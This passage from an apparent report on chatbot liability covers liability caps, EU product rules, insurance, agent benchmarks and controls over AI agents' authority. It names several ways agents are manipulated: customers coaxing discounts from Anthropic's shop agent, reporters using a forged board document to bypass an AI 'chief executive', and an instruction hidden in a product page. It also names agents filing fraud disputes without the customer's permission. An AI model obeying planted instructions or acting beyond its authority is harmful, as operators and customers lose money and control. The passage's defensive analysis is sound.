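Courts don't enforce every cap. German law restricts standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence or for breach of a contract's essential duties, even between businesses. California law governs Sierra's agreement, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That ruling would help an operator whose vendor deliberately harmed it, but it wouldn't cover an ordinary hallucination, which isn't wilful.

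### Claims outside the contract

All four companies wrote their liability limits broadly enough to cover negligence claims, which an operator might bring against its vendor to try to avoid the contract. Anthropic's terms mention negligence explicitly.

If the operator has no contract with the model developer, there may be no cap on the developer's liability, but negligence law generally restricts the operator's claim. English and American courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damaged property. They usually require something more, such as a defendant who took on responsibility for the claimant's affairs. A developer has rarely done that for any one of the thousands of businesses that use its model through intermediaries.

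A negligence claim against the developer must also show that the harm was of a kind the developer could reasonably have foreseen. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know an airline's refund rules, which documents the airline supplied or how the airline instructed the model. If a shop uses a coding model to assess warranty claims, the developer can fairly say that it never expected that use and could not have tested for it.

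That reply is much weaker for customer service, one of the most obvious commercial uses of a language model. A developer can foresee that customers will ask about refunds and that the model will occasionally invent an answer. A stronger argument would be that the developer had warned operators about this risk and left the testing to them, because only they knew the right answers.

Blaming the vendor can still reduce what an operator pays its customer, and California's AB 316 does not bar that defence. That defence did not help the clinic in Hamm, and the clinic's agreement with its contractor would determine whether it could recover its costs from the contractor.

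### The two EU directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't help a company recover from its vendor or the model developer when a chatbot states a false refund policy. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that operates a chatbot can't. The directive covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the individual did not use professionally. A customer who has only lost $650 has suffered none of these. According to the preamble, purely financial loss should not by itself trigger liability. Someone injured by a defective product can also recover lost earnings, because that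 financial loss follows from the injury.

The EU left financial loss to contract law and national negligence law because strict liability for all of it would be close to unlimited. A manufacturer can roughly predict how many people a faulty heater might burn, but one false sentence can cause financial losses of any size to any number of people.

Even a physical injury might not be enough. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the newspaper's instructions to leave grated horseradish on her foot for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, a court will have to decide whether the answer is mere information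 or a failure of the software that produced it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 and withdrew in 2025, was better suited to financial loss. It was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals, and it covered any kind of damage that national law recognised.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, but most customer-service chatbots would not have counted as high-risk. A court could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output. For a chatbot that was not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where the claimant would have found the link excessively difficult to prove. In that case, a customer who had shown that the travel company never tested its chatbot on refund questions might not have had to prove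 that testing would have prevented the false answer.

The customer would still have had to prove the lack of testing. The proposal also would not have changed the size of a vendor's contractual cap, so when it was withdrawn, customers lost a modest advantage and operators lost very little.

### A vendor as its clients' agent

An American employment case has opened a more direct way to pursue a vendor. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application was rejected, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging race, age and disability discrimination.

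In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let the plaintiff argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that Workday's clients had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited anyone.

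The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began almost four years ago but is still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In 2025 the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants so that they could join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday replied that the federal age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from neutral practices that disadvantage older people, HR Dive reports. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing says that an order of 6 March 2026 on part of the complaint changed little. In July, Workday was still seeking an early appeal on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026).

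The ruling fits chatbots imperfectly because it concerns federal discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include its agents. That definition gives a court a textual reason to hold a vendor directly liable, and the law on false statements and contracts has no equivalent. The closest parallel would be an AI agent that decides refund claims for a retailer, since the retailer has handed over a decision its staff used to make. Sierra's agreement disclaims an agency relationship, but a court would look at what the vendor actually does.

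The theory could even hurt operators. It would let a customer sue the vendor as well, while the operator remained liable. If the customer recovered money from the vendor, the vendor could then seek reimbursement from the operator under the indemnity in their contract.

### Insurance

An operator that can't recover from its vendor may try to claim on its insurance. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries, damaged property and certain other harms such as defamation. The broadest version excludes all of these harms when generative AI causes them.

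These exclusions received a lot of attention, but they make little difference when a chatbot misstates a refund policy, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss anyway. They matter more when a chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud or gives advice that injures someone.

Claims over financial loss usually fall under errors and omissions insurance, which British insurers call professional indemnity. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much wider AI exclusion for this and other types of insurance. It applies to promises allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer-service agent, so it would remove the cover that the invented travel company needs. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a negligent false statement, whether a clerk or a chatbot made it.

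Even then, the legal basis of the customer's claim affects who pays. Insurers typically exclude liability that a business took on by contract, and they don't treat money it already owed as an insured loss. An insurer might therefore compensate customers for a careless statement about refunds but refuse to cover a discount that the company must honor because the chatbot promised it. It would also have good grounds to refuse to cover a refund that was due by statute but that the chatbot wrongly denied. Fines are often uninsurable.

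A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers damages and legal costs when a customer or other outsider sues over an AI tool that underperformed. The Financial Times reported at launch that the policy pays only if the tool performs worse than Armilla initially expected. A chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85% would qualify.

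That condition could defeat the travel company's claim. If its chatbot gave the false answer in 4,000 of 400,000 conversations, the error affected only 1% of them, and overall accuracy might still be above the agreed level even though the company lost $2.6 million. An operator buying such a policy should ask for a trigger based on accuracy in specific subjects, such as refunds, as well as overall accuracy.

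Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, including guarantees that vendors give their clients. This can solve part of the vendor problem, because a small vendor can afford to guarantee a certain accuracy if a large insurer covers the guarantee. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links cover for AI agents to an audit of how they behave.

The excess, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays itself, is as important to check as the exclusions. With an excess of $1,000 per claim, an insurer would pay nothing on 4,000 separate claims of $650. If the policy treats claims with a common cause as one claim, the travel company pays only one excess, but one limit then applies to the whole loss. With a $1 million limit and the full $120,000 from its vendor, the company would still bear about $1.48 million of the $2.6 million loss.

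No insurer seems to have publicly reported paying a claim over a customer-service chatbot's false statement. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt $812.02, which would fall below the excess on almost any commercial policy. Without a record of claims, insurers have little basis for pricing the risk, which may explain why some exclude it and others insure only systems they have tested.

### Who should bear the loss?

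Vendors defend their terms by pointing out that operators control deployment. In its guide for customers' legal teams, Intercom says the customer must test Fin before it goes live, even if Intercom's own templates supplied the instructions. The operator knows its refund rules, decides whether the chatbot may discuss them and receives the complaints when the chatbot gets them wrong. If an old policy page caused the error, only the operator could have known the page was out of date.

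The opposing argument is that a vendor can often prevent an error more cheaply than the company can. About 8,000 companies use Fin, which resolves two million customer issues a week, according to The AI Economy's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026). A vendor of that size can see the same kind of mistake at hundreds of clients and build one check that stops it for all of them. A shop with one chatbot would have to find the flaw itself and probably couldn't fix it, because it can't change the vendor's software.

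Competition might push vendors to accept more responsibility if buyers could compare error rates. Intercom's terms make the comparison harder by forbidding customers to publish information about how its services perform.

Making vendors fully liable would also cause problems. A flaw in shared software can affect thousands of operators in the same week, and a vendor that earned $120,000 from each could not pay $2.6 million to each. The vendor would have to raise its prices steeply, and careful operators would end up subsidizing careless ones.

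Dividing the loss by its cause makes more sense. The operator should pay when it supplied a wrong document or gave the chatbot a task it had never tested. The vendor should carry a larger share when its software contradicts a correct document, as happened to the travel company, because the operator had done its part and the vendor was best placed to add a check. A contract could do this by setting a higher cap on the vendor's liability for that kind of failure. Without logs showing which passages the software retrieved for each answer, the parties would end up arguing about the cause.

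## How should an organisation authorise an AI agent to act in its name?

Operators usually bear most of the loss when their chatbots make mistakes, so they should decide in advance what a chatbot may tell customers, promise them and do for them. An operator can give an AI agent more authority once it has proved reliable, as a manager does with a sales clerk. There is a fair amount of evidence on how reliable these agents are, but most of it comes from tests with simulated customers.

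### How well AI agents follow company rules

The best-known tests are the tau-bench family, which researchers at the vendor Sierra started in 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a fictional shop and a fictional airline, each with a customer database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following a private instruction. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

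When the conversation ends, software checks that the database matches the only correct result and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. This makes the score objective but misses some policy breaches. For example, an agent can pass even if it processed a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires.

A company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, so the paper also introduced a measure of consistency. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks. If the agent succeeds in c out of n trials of one task, the estimate for that task is:

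pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75%. There are 15 ways to choose four of its six successes and 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, so its pass^4 is about 21%.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and failed others often. An operator can therefore give the agent the requests it handles consistently and keep the rest for staff.

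The researchers also removed the written policy. GPT-4o's score fell from 33% to 11% at the airline but only from 61% to 57% in the shop, where common sense was usually enough. An operator should therefore focus its testing on rules that can't be guessed from common sense.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, ran recent models on a corrected Japanese version in October. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much harder test, set in a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of them.

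| Test | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 90.7% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Shop | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 84.5% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Telecom support | – | 99.4% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Bank with 698 documents | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |

Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has the latest banking score. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the right documents, the best score was about 40%, so searching for documents is only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that many models carry out the right action and then do something extra without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, agents also do worse when speaking to customers, with the best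 voice agent reaching 67% in April 2026, against about 85% for text.

An agent can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The models reached the right result in 69% of conversations, but reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. An agent might correctly file a dispute over a card payment, for example, but not tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. The gap is too large to ignore, though the exact figures are rough. The strongest current models were not tested, and the automated grader agreed with a human expert in 88% of the conversations they compared.

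The tests also have faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Yano and colleagues found that one small model scored 93% on airline tasks because the test discarded conversations in which the model returned an empty answer. Counting those as failures reduced its score to 29%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers behave differently from real ones. These scores can help an operator choose a model, but the operator has to test its own rules on its own customers' questions before granting the agent any authority.

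### Project Vend

In the most informative trial with real customers, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

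In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, had better records of customers and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Financial concessions needed approval from a second AI agent, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the shop mostly stopped losing money, but the chief executive contributed little to this. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The chief executive was also a Claude model and was easy to persuade for the same reasons as Claudius.

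Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, which hosted a similar machine, bypassed the chief executive with a forged document saying that the board had suspended its powers. Both groups of customers were trying to outwit the agent for fun, so ordinary shoppers would probably cause less damage. Even so, any operator can guard against such forgeries by adopting the rule that nothing a customer writes or uploads should be able to change an agent's authority.

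### What a 0.5% error rate costs

Suppose a British online furniture shop has 200,000 chatbot conversations a year, and its chatbot handles 99.5% of them correctly. It makes 1,000 errors a year (200,000 × 0.005). If an error costs £40 on average, the expected loss is £40,000 a year. If the chatbot handled 84.5% correctly, which was Claude Fable 5's score on the shop tasks, it would make 31,000 errors, though many real questions, such as where a parcel is, are easier than those tasks.

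The average hides how unevenly the costs fall:

| Number of errors | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | £0 | £0 |
| 90 | £100 | £9,000 |
| 10 | £3,100 | £31,000 |

Suppose the ten expensive errors all occur among 2,000 requests involving more than £500. If an employee reviews each of those requests at a cost of £2 and catches eight of the ten errors, the shop spends £4,000 on reviews and loses £6,200 on the two errors the employee misses. Its total cost falls from £40,000 to £19,200. Halving the chatbot's error rate would save about as much, but the shop can decide who reviews large refunds and has little control over how good the model is.

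This calculation treats errors as independent. But one outdated page can cause a chatbot to give thousands of customers the same wrong answer within weeks, so a bad year can cost far more than £40,000.

The shop also needs evidence for the 99.5% figure. If the true error rate were 0.5%, a test of 600 conversations would have only about a 5% chance of producing no errors, so 600 conversations without an error are reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. The shop should repeat the test when its vendor changes the model or the company that hosts it, since both affect the score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*.

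### Authority to inform, to offer and to act

An operator can separately authorise a chatbot to give information, make offers and carry out transactions. Each power carries a different legal risk. Separating them can also weaken a claim of apparent authority, because a customer has less reason to believe a price quoted by a chatbot that visibly only answers questions about delivery.

BMW Toronto's chatbot made a buy-back offer that was reportedly about $7,000 more than the car was worth. The editor of Canadian Auto Dealer concluded from this case that a system can answer routine questions or book appointments with little oversight, but should need human approval before it makes a binding purchase offer or approves credit.

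A model with permission only to inform can still write "You can have it for £400." Removing its access to the order system stops it from completing that sale but not from writing the sentence. Offers should therefore appear only in a separate box that the shop's software generates, and the chat should direct customers there.

Refusals need a separate rule. If a customer may have a legal right to a refund, the agent should be able to grant the refund or pass the request to an employee, but not reject it. This takes staff time and attracts some hopeless claims, but a wrongful refusal leaves the company in breach of its legal duty to the customer.

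Human agents also have implied authority to do whatever a task reasonably requires. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who has to send a document overnight for at most $100 and may choose the courier. An assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Software can't repay anything, so its operator should list the transactions the agent may carry out and block all others.

### Prices and refunds from ordinary code

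Ordinary code, not a language model, should calculate what a customer pays or gets back. When someone asks for a refund, the model can identify the order and the reason. The code then looks up the delivery date and the price, applies the refund rule and inserts the amount into the reply. If the customer sues, the company can show that it took care over the figure, and a court can see which price the company intended.

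In the original tau-bench benchmark, the airline's agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for, but the software rejects any payment method that isn't in the passenger's profile, even if the agent would allow it. Wrong details or wrong information caused more than half of GPT-4o's failures in the retail tasks, and code can prevent many such errors.

Code repeats a mistake every time it runs, as the Singapore seller of the S$66 printers found. It also can't apply a rule such as "be generous with loyal customers" until someone decides what that means. Having a second model interpret such rules doesn't solve this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that every automated judge of policy compliance it tested matched human labels less often than a judge that always answered "compliant" would have. The human annotators also often disagreed with one another. The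 paper recommends turning policy clauses into conditions that software can check against recorded events, and keeping the clauses that need interpretation separate.

An organisation needs someone who knows the business to help build its agent. In Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, AI models built customer-service agents from a company's records. The best model working alone built agents that passed 24% of the tests, compared with 82% when an engineer who knew the business took part. The models asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements.

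### Caps and human approval

A cap on each transaction limits the cost of one error, and a daily cap limits the cost of an error repeated before anyone notices it. If the furniture shop caps goodwill payments at £25 each and £300 a day, a trick that spreads online overnight costs it £300. The software has to enforce the cap before the agent promises any money, because a customer who reasonably relied on a promise of £60 isn't bound by a cap they couldn't see.

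People can get round a transaction cap by splitting one claim into several, so the shop should also cap the total for each customer. The shop must never use a cap as a reason to refuse money that the law requires it to pay. When the agent reaches a cap, it should pass the customer to an employee.

An organisation can also use this arithmetic to help decide the amount above which a person should approve the agent's decisions. A review is worthwhile if the amount at stake, multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors the reviewer catches, exceeds the cost of the review. With a £2 review, a 0.5% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the threshold is £500 (£2 ÷ 0.004). If the reviewer catches only half, it rises to £800.

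Requiring an employee's approval works legally because the company isn't committed until the employee agrees, provided the chat makes this clear. In Europe, approval can also keep a significant decision outside the rules on fully automated decisions, but only if the employee really considers the case. That is hard to keep doing after seeing 199 correct proposals in a row. The shop can insert a few deliberately wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. Employees also make mistakes themselves, and the Canadian editor reminded dealers how often their used-car managers have overpaid.

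### What the customer sees and confirms

A limit on a chatbot's authority protects the company in a dispute if the customer could see the limit before relying on the chatbot. A furniture shop could write above the message box: "This assistant can apply published discount codes. Only our staff can agree any other price, and the assistant cannot change this rule." The last clause matters because a customer may persuade the chatbot to say it has special permission. The notice can't take away the customer's statutory rights.

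Before any order or refund, the customer should see and confirm a summary of the goods, price and main conditions. Yu and colleagues describe a strict version in which the agent can only prepare a draft, the customer confirms its details, and ordinary software submits it if those details still match. Confirmation records the terms in one place and, in most American states, removes a customer's right to undo an order they mistyped.

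It is unclear how much the strict version improves an agent's conduct. GPT-5.4 passed 20.8% of the tasks with this control and 0.8% without it, but nearly all of the difference came from checks that penalised the agent for submitting directly. When those checks were excluded, it passed 20.8% with the control and 18.3% without it, a gap that could be chance. Confirmation also catches only the errors that customers want to correct, so it won't stop a customer who has talked a chatbot into an 80% discount.

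### Records and corrections

If a dispute reaches court, the company will need to show what the chatbot said and why. A useful record contains the whole conversation, the notices on the screen at the time, the passages and document versions the model received, the result from the code, and the name of any employee who approved the outcome. This record can prove either side's case, and privacy law limits how long the company may keep it. Emailing each customer a transcript gives both sides the same record of the conversation.

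Speed matters legally because a company can still withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted. UCDA, a car dealers' association, believes no enforceable contract existed when BMW Toronto called its customer to withdraw the offer.

A correction comes too late for people who have already bought something because of a wrong answer, so the operator also has to find them. Searching for the exact sentence may miss most of them, since a language model words its answers differently each time. If the records show which document each answer came from, the operator can find everyone who received an answer based on the outdated one.

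### What a signed mandate proves

So far the limits on an agent have existed only in its operator's own systems. A signed mandate is a digital document that states what an AI agent may do and that outsiders can check. Only the holder of a secret key can produce its signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered even one character of the document.

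Tobin South and colleagues proposed a general scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The scheme extends the standards that let people sign in to many websites with one account. One credential identifies the person and another identifies the AI agent. A third, the delegation token, records that this person has authorised this agent within stated limits. A shop can check all three before it deals with the agent.

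Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the idea to shopping. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs it to commit itself to the price, and the customer signs a "cart mandate" that approves those exact goods. A customer who wants the agent to buy later without asking signs an "intent mandate" instead, such as one for two concert tickets at no more than £150. A third mandate shows the bank or card network that an AI agent took part and whether the customer was present.

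A cart mandate is good evidence that someone with the customer's key approved a particular purchase. It doesn't show that the customer read the details, that nobody had borrowed their phone, or that the goods match the shop's description. An intent mandate proves less, because the customer signs it without seeing the purchase. If they asked for "good seats" and the agent bought two behind a pillar, the signature doesn't show whether the agent did what they wanted.

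Blycha and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that current protocols can't establish whether anyone validly granted the agent's authority. Suppose a junior employee with access to a company's key signs a mandate for £50,000 of office chairs. The signature is genuine, but the employee may have had no right to place the order. A court would have to ask what the company had led the seller to believe, as it would with a paper purchase order.

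Mandates would be most useful to operators as signed, published statements of their own agents' powers, though operators don't yet seem to use them much in this way. A shop, for example, could state that its agent may offer "discounts of up to 10% until 31 December". Few human customers would check the signature, so they would still need the plain notice above the chat, but a customer's AI agent could check the signature before every purchase.

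### When the customer also uses an AI agent

Two programs can form a contract even if neither the shop nor the customer reads the messages. The reason for holding a shop to its chatbot's words then also applies to the customer, who chose the agent and benefits from it. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. The seller had done nothing wrong, so the customer would probably have to pay. In Britain, the 14-day right to cancel wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover food that spoils quickly.

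A mandate changes the answer if it shows the other party the limit on the agent's authority. If a customer's agent presents a mandate for at most £100 and the shop accepts an order for £130, the shop could see that the agent was exceeding its authority and should not be able to enforce the order. If the agent presents no mandate, the shop cannot know the limit, and the customer is in the same position as a company that hid its discount rules in a prompt.

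American customers may also lose the right to undo a mistaken order if their own program places it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act grants this right for errors that an individual makes when dealing with a shop's program. If the customer's program orders 11 kettles by mistake, the individual arguably made no error. A shop that wants to avoid disputes can send the human customer a summary of the order and allow an hour to cancel.

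Riedl and Desai raise two further problems. One is loyalty. An agent may find the same item at $425 and $450 and choose the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. English law lets a buyer undo a contract if the seller secretly paid the buyer's human agent. Nobody knows whether a court would extend this to software, so a shop that pays an AI company for preferential treatment should insist that the company tells its users. The other is disclosure, because a seller may need to know whom an agent represents. For example, a shop can't sell kitchen knives to an AI agent without knowing whether its user is an adult.

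Each side can also try to manipulate the other's agent. The customer's agent might claim that a manager has approved half price, or the shop might hide an instruction in its product page telling the customer's agent to buy an extended warranty. The shop's best defence is to take prices only from its code and treat everything the other agent writes as a request. Its terms should also state that only a confirmed order forms a contract. Otherwise the two agents could exchange hundreds of offers in a few minutes, and a court might have to decide which one was binding.

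### A policy for the furniture shop

The furniture shop could put all of this into a short policy that a named manager signs and reviews whenever the model, the prompt or the shop's terms change.

| Request | What the agent may do alone | What goes to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Product facts, delivery, returns rules | Answer from approved text and link to it | Questions that the text doesn't answer |
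| Price or discount | Show the current price and apply published codes of up to 10% | Any other price |
| Cancellation within the legal period | Record it, acknowledge it with the date, and refund up to £500 when due | Refunds above £500, within one working day |
| Damaged or faulty goods | Collect photographs and approve refunds of up to £150 | Larger refunds and every proposed refusal |
| Goodwill payment | Pay up to £25 an order, £50 a customer each year and £300 a day in total | Anything above these limits |
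| Order from a customer's AI agent | Sell at the current price within a valid mandate | Missing, expired or exceeded mandates |

If a customer cancels the purchase of a £1,200 sofa nine days after delivery, the agent records the cancellation immediately and has no power to refuse it. The refund is large enough to need an employee's approval. The legal deadline for paying isn't extended while the request waits, so the policy gives the employee only one working day.

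The agent can't create a discount code, even if another customer spends an hour arguing for 80% off, as in the English discount incident. The model might still write that the discount is agreed, but that message would be a weak basis for a claim because it would contradict the notice above the chat, the price box and the order summary.

The policy gives much less protection against an ordinary false statement. Suppose the approved text says that an oak table has an oil finish, and the agent wrongly adds that it can stay outside all winter. No cap or approval applies, because no money has moved. An employee notices the answer in a weekly sample of conversations and blocks it. Staff then search the records and find that 60 customers received the answer and 14 of them bought the table. The shop should write to all 60 and offer the 14 a refund. If the tables cost £400 each and every buyer accepts,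 the refunds come to £5,600, plus the cost of collecting the tables.
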